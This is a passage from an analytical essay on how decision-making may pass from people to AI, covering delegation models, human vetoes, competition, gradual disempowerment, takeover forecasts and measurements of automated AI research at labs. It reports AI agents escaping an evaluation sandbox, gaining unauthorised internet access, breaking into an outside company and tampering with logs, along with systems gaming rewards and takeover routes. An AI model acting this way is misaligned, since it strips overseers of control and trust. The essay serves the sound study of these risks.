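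Li and colleagues also consider a fixed delay between finding an improvement and using it in research. Any such delay, however short, prevents progress from becoming infinite at a finite date, which agrees with Ord's result about rounds. Growth could still be very fast. With a three-month delay and r at about 1.39, the logarithm of software quality eventually doubles about every 6.4 months. At that rate, software that had become 100 times better would be about 10,000 times better 6.4 months later, and about 100 million times better after another 6.4. The proof assumes that every improvement is delayed, so it doesn't cover systems that can use some improvements immediately.

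### Before and after

Thorstad divides the singularity hypothesis into three parts: a quantity, a claim that its growth will accelerate, and a claim that this acceleration will cause a discontinuity in human history. The mathematics concerns the second part. It gives little reason to expect machine ability to become infinite at an exact moment. A date when ability becomes infinite in a model also wouldn't identify when machines surpassed people, which could happen years earlier and at different times for different skills.

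A historian might still identify a clear before and after. Ord points out that AI research could become dangerously fast even if the shape of the curve stayed the same. If AI made progress ten times as fast, a government elected for five years would see as much progress before the next election as would have taken 50 years at the old pace. How sudden this seemed would depend on how quickly people and institutions could respond.

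Suppose the system that recommends hospital closures gets a new version after every round in Solomonoff's example, and no round can take less than a month. An 18-month audit would fall behind after two years, when the rounds shorten to one year. A six-month audit would keep up until three and a half years, and a two-month audit would keep up for only three months longer. Audits of different lengths fall behind at different times, but those times are very close together once the rounds are short.

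## Why might decisions pass from people to machines?

Greater intelligence makes decisions more likely to pass from people to machines, but it isn't enough by itself. A system that improves every month still can't close a hospital unless somebody gives it that power or it takes it. People might choose to delegate, or feel forced to because their rivals have. Decisions might come too fast for people to make. People might also lose influence gradually, without anyone deciding that they should. Finally, machines with goals of their own might seize control, which is the only one of these routes that requires machines to disobey.

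### Choosing to delegate

In *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020) added an AI to Aghion and Tirole's model of a boss and a subordinate. The boss decides whether a human or the AI makes the final choice among several projects. The AI finds the boss's favourite project with probability E. The human finds his own favourite with probability e, which rises with effort. Whichever one doesn't make the final choice can report what it found to the other.

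As in the original model, the boss's favourite is worth B to her and the human's is worth αB. Her expected payoff is:

- eαB + (1 − e)EB if the human decides;
- EB + (1 − E)eαB if the AI decides.

If the human worked equally hard no matter who decided, the person delegating the decision would do better with the AI in charge, because it would pick the option she prefers whenever the human and the AI each found one. But the human works less hard when the AI decides, since his discovery then matters only if the AI finds nothing. Athey and colleagues call this drop in effort "falling asleep at the wheel".

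Suppose a minister has to put either an official or an AI in charge of a set of decisions. The official's favourite option is worth 90 per cent as much to the minister as her own, and her favourite is worth half as much to the official as his. Without an AI, he succeeds 80 per cent of the time and the minister gets 72 per cent of the best possible result. If the cost of effort rises with its square, the model gives these figures, in per cent:

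| AI's success rate | Official's success rate if he decides | Official's success rate if the AI decides | Minister's result if the official decides | Minister's result if the AI decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 72 | 64 | 70 | 66 |
| 60 | 56 | 32 | 77 | 72 |
| 80 | 48 | 16 | 85 | 83 |
| 95 | 42 | 4 | 93 | 95 |

The weakest AI makes the minister worse off than having none, because the official's effort falls by more than the AI contributes. She should switch to the AI once its success rate passes 87.5 per cent. At that point her result is the same either way, but switching lowers the official's success rate from 45 to 10 per cent. Authority within an office can therefore pass from a person to a machine in a day without any visible change in results. The minister would know about the switch, but patients might not. She could also reverse it, though the model doesn't account for any skill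 the official loses in the meantime.

Athey and colleagues also found that an organisation may benefit from a worse AI. If it is best for the AI to decide but human effort still matters, the organisation may want a less reliable system than it could build. If it is best for the human to decide, the organisation may want an "antagonistic" AI, biased towards options the human dislikes, so that the human works harder to avoid them.

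For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua paid 181 professional recruiters to judge 44 job applications each on mathematical ability. Some had help from an AI that was right about 85 per cent of the time and others from one that was right about 75 per cent, and they knew which one they had. Recruiters with the better AI spent less time on each application and followed its advice more often. They also scored lower on a measure that combined accuracy with confidence, although the difference in plain accuracy was small and uncertain.

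A sceptic could reply that none of this is a handover, because the minister chose to delegate and can reverse that choice. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that people routinely delegate decisions while keeping ways to change the objectives, the rules and who has authority. Delegation supports the decision claim only if people also give up those powers or become unable to use them. Nor does delegation show that the machine decides better, since Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb found in *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* that people will delegate some decisions that human input would have improved.

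### When does a human veto help?

Many organisations let a machine make recommendations that a person can overrule. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, calculated from Dell'Acqua's results that recruiters using an AI that was 85 per cent accurate were right only about 74 per cent of the time. They would have done better by accepting every recommendation.

Suppose a machine answers 95 per cent of yes-or-no questions correctly and an official answers 80 per cent correctly, and their mistakes are independent. On average, 1,000 questions will divide like this:

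| | Official right | Official wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Machine right | 760 | 190 |
| Machine wrong | 40 | 10 |

The official and the machine disagree on 230 of the 1,000 questions, and the machine is right on 190 of those, or about 83 per cent. The official would get 950 answers right by always accepting the machine's answer, but only 800 by overruling it whenever they disagree.

The veto improves accuracy only if the official is good enough at telling when the machine is wrong. If the official overrules the machine on 30 of the 40 questions that only the machine gets wrong, and on 20 of the 190 that only the machine gets right, the number of right answers rises from 950 to 960. If the official wrongly overrules it 60 times instead of 20, the number falls to 920. To break even, the official has to be 4.75 times as likely to overrule the machine when it is wrong as when it is right. If the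 machine's accuracy rises to 99 per cent, the official has to be 24.75 times as likely, and even a perfect veto would add only eight right answers.

A human veto over a machine's decisions can be worthwhile even when it lowers accuracy. Suppose a machine decides which hospitals to close, half of them should close, and mistakes are equally common in both directions. An official who blocks every closure they disagree with will lower accuracy from 95 to 87.5 per cent. The veto is still worthwhile if wrongly closing a hospital does more than 4.75 times as much harm as wrongly keeping one open. The case for a veto is therefore strongest when one of the two mistakes is very hard to undo.

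People's mistakes are rarely fully independent of the machine's, especially if they see its answer first. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments, nearly all of which gave a person the last word. When people were more accurate than the AI, the two together tended to do better than either alone. When the AI was more accurate, the two together tended to do worse than the AI alone. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73 per cent of the time, people 55 per cent, and the two together 69 per cent. With pictures of birds, the AI also scored 73 per cent, but people scored 81 and the two together 90. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves.

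People may still improve a machine's predictions even when they are less accurate than it is. *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* found that combining a machine's predictions with a weaker human's could beat combining the predictions of several machines that each outperformed the human. However, it is hard to know when to rely on the person. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalysed the studies behind Vaccaro and colleagues' results and found tentative evidence that people and AI worked together better when people learned how their decisions had turned out.

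### Keeping up with rivals

An official might keep a veto over a machine's decisions, even if it lowers accuracy by three points, because somebody has to be accountable. A company may feel that it would lose too much business to competitors if it did the same. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) expect firms that insist on strict human oversight to lose out to firms that don't. They expect the same of states that rely on people for defence and economic planning.

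Vinge argued in 1993 that progress towards superhuman machines would continue even if every government feared them. He thought the economic and military advantages of automation were so great that forbidding advances "merely assures that someone else will get them first". He also thought competition would undermine safety rules, because any rules strict enough to restrain a superhuman machine would make it less able than an unrestricted one, and rivals would favour the more dangerous version.

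Suppose two insurers use the machine from the veto example to settle claims. Each gets 92 per cent of claims right with human reviewers and 95 per cent without them, and also saves on salaries by dropping them. Both might prefer an industry with reviewers, but each gains by dropping its own, whatever the other does. Once one firm does so, the rest of the industry might follow within a few years. The firms would know what they had done, even if customers didn't. Any firm could bring its reviewers back, but it would bear the cost alone, so the industry would probably need a rule that bound every firm.

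The pressure to hand decisions to machines exists only where human review costs more than the value it adds. A company that sorted bird pictures, for example, would lose business if it fired its reviewers.

Vinge's argument also concerns who gets the machine first, but getting it first does not guarantee control over it. If a country's army obeys a machine that nobody can direct, the country cannot use that army. Competition therefore favours machines that are both powerful and obedient. It leads to a loss of control mainly when people overestimate how obedient the machines are or, as Good feared, worry more about their rivals than about the machines.

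In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) rejects the idea that technology develops by its own logic. He cites the historian Roland, who compares a new military technology to an open door that people still have to decide to walk through. The comparison is a fair reply to Vinge's claim that the singularity will happen if it can. It is less reassuring in the case of the insurers, because each makes its decision under pressure from the other.

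### Decisions too fast for people

Competition also shortens the time available for each decision. Kulveit and colleagues quote a scenario by Critch and Russell in which companies automate to work faster, then prefer to trade with other automated companies because those deals close sooner. The companies eventually form a closed "production web" that supplies itself and has no commercial reason to protect people, and humans never agree on when to slow it down.

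Large numbers of decisions and short deadlines cause different problems for people who check a machine's decisions. Someone who takes ten minutes to check a decision can check 48 in an eight-hour day. If a system makes 4,800 a day, the checker can still sample 1 per cent and may discover a systematic fault. But if each decision takes effect within a second, the checker can't stop any of them, even if there are only five a day.

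AI research may become too fast for people to follow. Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training chatbots on human feedback and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, said in October 2026 that large parts of it would soon be "extremely hard" for people to keep up with. According to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), he expects people to depend on AI systems to measure and review other AI systems, which may be able to hide what they are doing. People could still choose the reviewing system, but without an independent way to test its honesty, they would have to ask the machine how to control it, like the humans in Good's scenario.

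When a decision passes to a machine because people are too slow, it does so at a fairly exact point, when the time allowed falls below the time a person needs. Different decisions would reach that point at different times, and anyone with the system's logs could see when. People could reverse the handover by allowing more time, unless someone else set the deadline.

However, most of the decisions that matter to the decision claim are not urgent. Budgets and constitutional amendments take months by design. When decisions must be fast, people can make them in advance by writing the rule that a machine applies, as the lender with ten million applicants did. Speed is a more serious threat to human decision-making in war and cyberattacks, where an opponent sets the pace, and it would become a more serious threat in AI research if runaway progress occurred.

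### Losing influence gradually

Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, states and cultures serve people as well as they do partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. The main reason, they argue, is that none of these systems has ever been able to run without people, so there is no precedent for what happens when one can. Their main argument does not depend on a sudden jump in machines' ability or on machines disobeying people.

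In the United States, about 60 per cent of national income has gone to workers for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy. If AI did the work, most people would lose their wages and therefore much of their influence over what companies produce. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people might be richer than today, through benefits or shares, while a growing part of the economy served purposes unrelated to them. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems would outbid people for land and energy until some could no longer afford necessities.

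States have needed their citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies would need its citizens less, much as governments with large oil revenues can ignore their populations. Soldiers can also refuse to fire on a crowd, while an automated force might obey the order. Culture has depended on people too, because ideas that destroyed the communities holding them tended to disappear with those communities. If AI systems could create ideas and pass them to one another, a harmful idea could outlast its human believers.

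Kulveit and colleagues give three reasons to doubt that these systems would correct each other. First, a system that needs correcting can influence the others, as when tobacco companies used their money to shape both laws and public attitudes. Second, a correction can move the problem elsewhere. If the state taxed AI companies to pay everyone an income, it would gain power over citizens just as it stopped needing their taxes, and citizens would depend on it remaining responsive to them. Third, the incentives to replace people exist in all three systems at once, so there may be no system left that can correct the others.

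People who own the machines might still lose power. Kulveit and colleagues cite Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, which lost power to industrial entrepreneurs despite starting from a very strong position.

But the oil states and the English aristocracy are both cases of power moving from some people to others. They make it plausible that most people could lose their say, which Wood would call an economic singularity if a few human owners stayed in charge. For machines to make the important decisions, the rulers and owners would have to lose control as well, which has much less historical precedent. Kulveit and colleagues describe how this might happen if politicians ask AI systems what laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law is.

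Jedlička makes a different objection, that every feedback loop in the account pushes in the same direction. In it, society slides into catastrophe without serious opposition, although new technologies have usually provoked conflict. He expects people to react to what they believe AI will do, just as depositors who fear a bank's collapse can cause one by withdrawing their money. He calls the resulting upheaval a "social singularity", which could come well before any technological one.

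Kulveit and colleagues do discuss resistance. They say that people can still intervene, but expect limits on AI's influence to serve mostly as stopgaps. Jedlička gives good reasons to expect people to resist, but not to expect them to succeed. His objection is strongest for the early years, when workers can still strike and soldiers can still disobey, and it weakens as people lose those powers.

This loss of influence would be slow and hard to see, because incomes could rise, crime could fall and elections could continue on schedule while it happened. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the complexity of laws and the share of major company decisions made mainly by AI systems. They call the eventual loss "effectively irreversible" because the tools for reversing it would have stopped working. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* applies a stricter test, counting disempowerment as permanent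 only if people have lost their influence and have no realistic means of ever restoring it. By that test, a loss of influence could last decades without being permanent. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) adds that humanity might keep control of the things it cares about without directly controlling the AI systems, so a falling human share of decisions would not by itself show that humanity had lost control.

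### Seizure by misaligned systems

The remaining possibility is that machines take control against people's wishes. In November 2026 Christiano gave three public lectures in Toronto and began with what he called his most important sentence, that "there is a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". In the transcript, Christiano and Wiblin's *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), he defines a takeover as AI systems pursuing goals and "call[ing] the shots" as humans do today. He says that anyone who tried to stop them, including the American president, would be as ineffective as one person trying to stop the US military. This is very close to the decision claim, which also says that nobody could undo the change.

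Christiano put the chance of a takeover at about even if developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could. He didn't expect them to do that, so he hoped the real figure was much lower, but he thought the risk would remain exceptionally high even with realistic government responses. In September he had estimated a 4 per cent chance of a catastrophic loss of control within one year and 15 per cent within three, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026). These figures don't necessarily conflict, because the even odds apply only to the most reckless development, and a 15 per cent chance of losing control of the world is a high risk.

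He also told the audience that he had no quantitative model and no similar past events to draw on, so any number was a subjective opinion. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) said he had long believed that AI would take off fairly gradually and that people would make it safe. His change of mind therefore deserves more weight than the same warning from a habitual pessimist, but the case still depends on his reasons.

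Decisions might pass from people to machines mainly because training rewards AI systems for high scores, and the systems increasingly cheat and lie to get them. When developers penalise cheating, the systems sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. Christiano's chief example is a security test in which AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating took over the computing cluster that ran the evaluation. He thinks they followed almost the same course that a takeover attempt would. But they didn't treat people as obstacles, and they didn't aim for complete control. Those two differences separate cheating on a test from overthrowing a government, so the incident is better evidence that AI systems will break rules than that they will try to seize power.

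The usual argument that machines might take decisions from people rests on the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that power helps with almost any goal, so capable systems with very different goals would all seek it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the case for an existential threat needs a strong version of this thesis, and that neither the leading informal argument nor the mathematical theorems about power-seeking establish it. For instance, a system with the goal of filing tax returns accurately might benefit from extra computing power without having any reason to fight a war for it.

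*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) partly supports Thorstad's objection. An agent's options often can't be ranked by how much power they bring, so the thesis that agents will seek power does little to help predict which option an agent will choose. The thesis is more predictive when an agent has a chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. Thorstad's objection is therefore weaker against the systems that worry Christiano most, because Christiano expects AI that could outperform people at almost everything.

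A seizure could be much more sudden than the other kinds of handover, and people might not see it coming. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes Christiano's view that current risk assessment and governance are probably not mature enough to detect when things start to go wrong. The machines would still need a way to win, and Christiano's lectures list hacking, political persuasion, drones, robots and new weapons. Several of these are easier to use against a society that already depends on machines. If a government had automated its army to keep up with its rivals, for example, fewer people could refuse the machines' orders.

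## How far have decisions already passed to machines?

AI companies provide the most detailed measurements of delegation to machines, because they use their newest systems before anyone else and some publish figures on how much work they hand over. Most of these figures count work, such as lines of code or completed tasks, rather than decisions. Machines can take over work without taking over the decisions, just as a typist can type a whole law without deciding anything in it. They can also make important decisions while doing little of the work.

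### Who writes the code?

By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code Anthropic added to its codebase, up from low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic counted the lines of production code it could trace to Claude. The rest included some of Claude's lines that the tracing missed and files generated by other software, so people typed less than a fifth of the code.

Counting lines of code is a poor way to measure who decides, because thousands of routine lines may matter less than the one that sets how much computing power an experiment gets. A better indication is that staff now give Claude a goal and often let it choose the method. In one case, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude a little text and access to the computing cluster, and in about two hours it traced the crashes to a single debugging setting.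 Once the engineer had decided that the crashes needed fixing, Claude decided where to look and what to test. Those decisions were real, but narrow and easy to reverse.

The person who approves a code change has formal authority over it, but whether they also have real authority depends on how carefully people still read the code. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. An engineer who spent the same time on review as before could give each line only an eighth as much attention. Human review has become a bottleneck, and an automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes before they are merged. Anthropic calculated that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's website.

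So Claude writes and checks much of the code before a person approves it. To find out how much authority the person keeps, an auditor would need to know how often people reject changes that the automated reviewer has passed. One employee told colleagues that on days when everything breaks, "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

### Work with only high-level supervision

Anthropic also tracks how closely people direct the work, using an Epoch AI scale that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where the work is fully automated. At AL3, the AI does large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it can do most of a task "from a high-level prompt" while a human supervises (Anthropic, quoted in Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*).

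In August 2026, 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI R&D was at AL4. Chan and colleagues put the share at 1 per cent in March, and Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that it was below 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above, so roughly two-thirds was at AL3, where a person still directs the AI closely. None of the work Anthropic measured was at AL5, where a system would identify a problem, decide what to do about it, and build, test and deploy the solution with nobody involved.

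At AL4 a person chooses the task and can stop it, while the system makes most of the choices in between. The index, which Anthropic compiled from Slack messages and other internal records, can't show whether supervisors examined those choices or just accepted the result. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that companies have no standard method for such measurements, and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work carries its own risks. In an earlier survey by Anthropic, staff said they used Claude in 60 per cent of their work, but most said they could "fully delegate" no more than 20 per cent. The question about full delegation set a stricter standard than AL4, because it asked about work that people could hand over without checking.

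The scale of the work makes it hard to check. According to Mint, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August. An automated monitor examined every action before it took effect. That month it analysed more than a billion decisions and blocked roughly 21,000, or about one in 47,000. A second system looked for problems afterwards, flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and sent about 50 of the most serious cases to people.

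People therefore saw about one in every 2,000 flagged transcripts, and machines chose which ones. Most of the billion decisions were probably trivial, like opening a file, and no company could have a person approve each one. The low rate of blocked actions could mean that the agents rarely did anything wrong, or that the monitor rarely detected it when they did. Anthropic could test this by planting harmful actions and counting how many the monitor caught.

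### Tasks that agents finish unaided

OpenAI measures how often its agents finish the tasks that researchers give them. A November 2026 update to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimated that agents completed 46 per cent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 per cent. Agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs, 35 per cent at launching them, and 25 per cent at writing the code that runs finished models for users.

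OpenAI acknowledged, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), that some of the improvement may come from researchers learning which tasks to delegate. For example, if agents succeed at 70 per cent of easy tasks and 10 per cent of hard ones, and a fifth of their tasks are easy, their overall success rate is 22 per cent. If people learn to delegate mostly easy tasks, so that three-fifths are easy, the rate rises to 46 per cent without any improvement in the agents. Better task selection is unlikely to explain the whole rise at OpenAI, but the published averages don't show how much it explains.

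Even when an agent finishes a task unaided, a person has chosen the task and usually has to judge the result. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that agents still struggle with research judgement and experiment planning, and that their seemingly finished work can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) found that people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully over the previous six months.

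The September report also sorted the agents' output by type of work, and high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of it. This fits the idea that people still decide what to work on, but it is weak evidence, because the company measured output in tokens. An agent might write 50,000 tokens of code and then use 20 more to recommend that the team abandon the project. If the team always followed such recommendations, the agents would control the research agenda even though planning made up a tiny share of their output.

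A better test is where the ideas came from. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, the researchers responsible for pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) credited people with every idea they considered central. For GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, they said they had developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Infobae reports that one researcher credited Codex with key insights. Another took credit for the main idea but said it worked well only after Codex suggested a change. For both models, researchers in post-training and safety monitoring credited people with every idea they named.

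These are recollections, and people may have forgotten which suggestions came from a program or may be reluctant to credit it with their best ideas. Still, programs gain more real authority by helping to form people's ideas than by writing more of the code that implements them. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas for long.

### Choosing the next step

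Models do extremely well when someone else sets the goal. Anthropic asks each model it releases to speed up a small AI training program while passing the same correctness checks. The average speed-up rose from about threefold in May 2025 to about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speed-up. In the project on weak models supervising stronger ones, people chose the problem and the scoring, and the agents closed 97 per cent of the performance gap. Two human researchers had closed 23 per cent in about a week.

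Research also involves deciding what to try next when nobody has defined success. Anthropic tested Claude models on this using real sessions in which its researchers had worked with Claude on open-ended problems. It picked 129 moments when the researcher was about to take a detour, showed the models the session up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model's or the researcher's next step was better. The best model of November 2025 won 51 per cent of these comparisons, and the best model of April 2026 won 64 per cent.

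The choice of moments favours the models, because the researcher had gone wrong in all of them. When Anthropic ran the same test on 127 moments in which the researcher's next move was already strong, the models' suggestions won only about 20 per cent of the time.

Together, the two results give an estimate of how often the model would make the better suggestion. Suppose researchers go wrong at one decision in ten, and the model's suggestion is better at 64 per cent of those decisions and 20 per cent of the rest. The model would then have the better suggestion about 24 per cent of the time. That share would reach half only if researchers went wrong at about 68 per cent of their decisions. The estimate is rough because the 20 per cent figure covers several models and the judge was itself a Claude model. It suggests that a laboratory would probably get worse research if it let the model choose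 every step. Researchers who could recognise the model's better suggestions would gain from them, but that takes the same skill that makes a human veto useful.

In an 11-week outside assessment of AI R&D at Anthropic, METR also found that human researchers remained in control and used AI largely as a research assistant, even though AI accounted for most of a recent doubling in the pace of progress (The Indian Express, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*). METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said one conclusion was that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

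Outsiders can't check most of the reasons for these conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that nearly all the evidence on automated AI research comes from patchy releases that companies make voluntarily. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic promises to give evaluators from several outside organisations the kind of access its internal risk teams have.

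### Who decides what to train and release?

Decisions about which models to train and release are especially important because they determine which systems will take part in later decisions. OpenAI says people still set its research priorities and decide whether to "scale, pause, or deploy" its systems.

OpenAI's response to a security failure in July 2026 gives some evidence that this authority is real. During the security test that Christiano later cited, about 1,200 agents were supposed to work in isolation. According to Chan and colleagues, they coordinated through a makeshift message board, gained unauthorised internet access, broke into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to tamper with the records of their actions. For a while the agents had effective control over what they did, although nobody had authorised them to do it.

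People at OpenAI were able to stop important training work after discovering that agents had compromised the company's research infrastructure. They shut down a service used for training, then restored it with tighter restrictions. They also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models intended for release.

A second restriction had a more limited effect. On August 7, OpenAI confined Astra to more secure research environments after early evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities. Over the following week, the computing power going to Astra-class models in the training workloads OpenAI analysed fell by 59 per cent. Researchers moved most of the freed chips to other models, offsetting about 85 per cent of the decline. The company's leaders could stop work on one model, but total activity hardly changed because people found other uses for the valuable chips,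 not because a machine resisted the restriction.

People at Anthropic also decide which models to release to the public. METR found that several unreleased models, which had finished training between July and October 2026, contributed to the company's recent acceleration. Employees were already using them for research, so a model can influence what the company builds next even if it is never released. The decision to use a model internally may matter more than the decision to release it, and outsiders see less of it.

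Axios reported in November 2026 that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely, and that staff were debating whether to keep future ones for internal use only. This suggests that many of the people closest to the technology had little say in release decisions, but not that the models were making them. Competition limits the leaders' choices too. Anthropic writes that one laboratory could pause immediately on its own, but that this would mostly change which company was in front.

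### Doctors who keep the last word

In medicine, a machine can outperform physicians at diagnosis while they keep the authority to decide. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026) describes the company's study in *Science*, which tested its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, and generalist physicians on simulated cases. Both worked through the cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83 per cent of the time, and physicians with reference materials 36 per cent. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80 and 47 per cent.

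No patient's treatment depended on the answers, and outside the study physicians keep the formal authority to diagnose and treat. Aghion and Tirole's model gives an idea of how much real authority they might lose by adopting such a system. Suppose a physician follows her own diagnosis when she has worked out the right one, and otherwise accepts whatever the system proposes. If the two succeed independently at the rates in the study, the system correctly decides about 53 per cent of the very hard cases (0.64 × 0.83) and about 42 per cent of the emergency cases.

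This assumes that she knows when she is right, which doctors often don't. A less confident physician would hand over more decisions, and a more stubborn one fewer. A simulation also leaves out much of what doctors decide, such as whether a frail patient would want a risky operation.

### Private decisions

People have sole formal authority over decisions such as whether to leave a partner or send an angry message, so an AI system can gain real authority over these decisions only by influencing the person. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), by Mrinank Sharma, Miles McCain, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, looked for signs of this in about 1.5 million conversations with Claude. AI classifiers searched the conversations for signs that a user risked forming distorted beliefs, making value judgements that weren't really their own, or acting against their own values.

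Severe risks to beliefs appeared in about one conversation in 1,300 (roughly 1,150 conversations in the whole sample), to value judgements in about one in 2,100 (roughly 710), and to actions in about one in 6,000 (roughly 250). In some of these conversations, Claude wrote complete personal messages that users appeared to send word for word. The rates were higher in conversations about relationships and lifestyle. Users tended to rate the risky conversations more favourably than others, so a company that trained its models to please users could make the problem worse.

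Most conversations showed nothing like this, but so many people use AI that even rare effects could touch a large number of them. The study measured only the potential for disempowerment, because a transcript seldom shows what the user did next. It also can't show what the user would have done without Claude. Someone who sends an AI's apology word for word may have already decided to apologise and only wanted help with the wording.

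### Albania's minister

In September 2025 the Albanian prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as the minister responsible for public procurement. Diella had started as an assistant on the government's online services portal. Rama said that decisions on public tenders would move step by step from the ministries to Diella, and that this would make the tenders free of corruption.

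The decree that created Diella's post made Prime Minister Rama responsible for setting up and operating the virtual minister. Legally, Diella was closer to a tool of his office than to a cabinet colleague. The appointment therefore only seems to reverse the doctors' situation by giving a machine formal authority before anyone has shown that it has real authority.

A procurement system decides only what its operators let it decide. If officials write the requirements for a road contract so that only one firm qualifies, a machine that scores the bids perfectly will still choose that firm. The officials keep the real authority, and the machine's reputation for neutrality may make their influence harder to see. If Diella also set the requirements, more authority would pass to it or to the people who configured it. Diella's title of minister doesn't show how much authority has passed. Albania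 could show this by publishing the tenders on which Diella and the responsible officials disagreed and recording whose choice stood.

### How long people helped at chess

Chess has the longest record of what happens after machines overtake people. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. A year later Kasparov played a match in which both players could consult a computer. In 2005 an online "freestyle" tournament was open to any combination of people and machines. Two American amateurs with several ordinary computers won it, ahead of grandmasters who also used computers. The amateurs were good at deciding which program to consult and when to doubt its answer.

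People working with chess programs kept an advantage over programs alone for at least eight years after Deep Blue's victory, and probably for longer. Most accounts say the advantage ended in the 2010s, but no single match settled the date. Freestyle teams differed in their hardware, programs and opening preparation, so a win didn't prove that human judgement had made the difference. Correspondence chess, in which players may use programs and take days over a move, now offers little evidence either way because almost all top-level games end in draws.

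The human member of each team had formal authority over every move throughout this period, but real authority passed to the program as the person found fewer reasons to overrule it. Chess was an easy case for machines, since the rules never change and every game has a clear result. If people could contribute for years under those conditions, they may contribute for longer in fields like government, where people disagree about what counts as success. But AI is now improving much faster than chess programs were in 2005.

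### A threshold or a slope?

Steady improvement in AI can produce a rise as sudden as the one at Anthropic, from 1 to 26 per cent in five months. Suppose the difficulty of research tasks follows a bell curve, and AI can lead every task below a certain difficulty. If that level rises at a constant rate, and the share of tasks below it goes from 1 to 26 per cent in five months, the share at intervals of two and a half months will be about 1, 7, 26, 58 and 85 per cent. Although AI improves at the same rate throughout, the share rises fastest in the middle of this series because most tasks are of middling difficulty.

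This illustration shows that the steep rise is compatible with gradual progress, but it isn't a forecast for Anthropic, since nobody knows how the difficulty of its tasks is distributed. Progress in OpenAI's success rates and the chess record also looks more gradual than sudden, though it differs greatly between kinds of task.

So far, machines have mostly taken over decisions about how to reach goals that people have set. Even if the number of those decisions rises smoothly, the change could become abrupt if people stopped setting the goals. OpenAI's agents already launch some training runs. When a researcher has asked for the run, the agent is carrying out the researcher's decision. If an agent decided on its own that the company needed a new model and started training one, that would be among the most important decisions the company made that year. The command might be identical in both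 cases, so nobody could detect the change by counting automated launches.

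## Did humans make the important decisions before?

People at OpenAI and Anthropic still choose the goals, but they work for companies that must satisfy investors, keep up with competitors and obey governments. In *The Handover* (2023), David Runciman, a professor of politics at Cambridge, argues that states and corporations are themselves artificial decision-makers, and that people began giving them control in the seventeenth century. If he is right, humans had lost control of many important decisions long before anyone built a computer, which casts doubt on the claim that humans made the important decisions before the singularity.

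### Machines made of people

Runciman starts from *Leviathan* (1651), in which the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes compared the state to an automaton, a machine that moves itself by springs and wheels like a watch. The state's parts are people. Hobbes didn't think the state was intelligent. He thought groups tended to be more stupid than their members, and he wanted a state that would work even if its ruler was a fool. Runciman concludes that the state has superhuman power to act but no superhuman ability to think.

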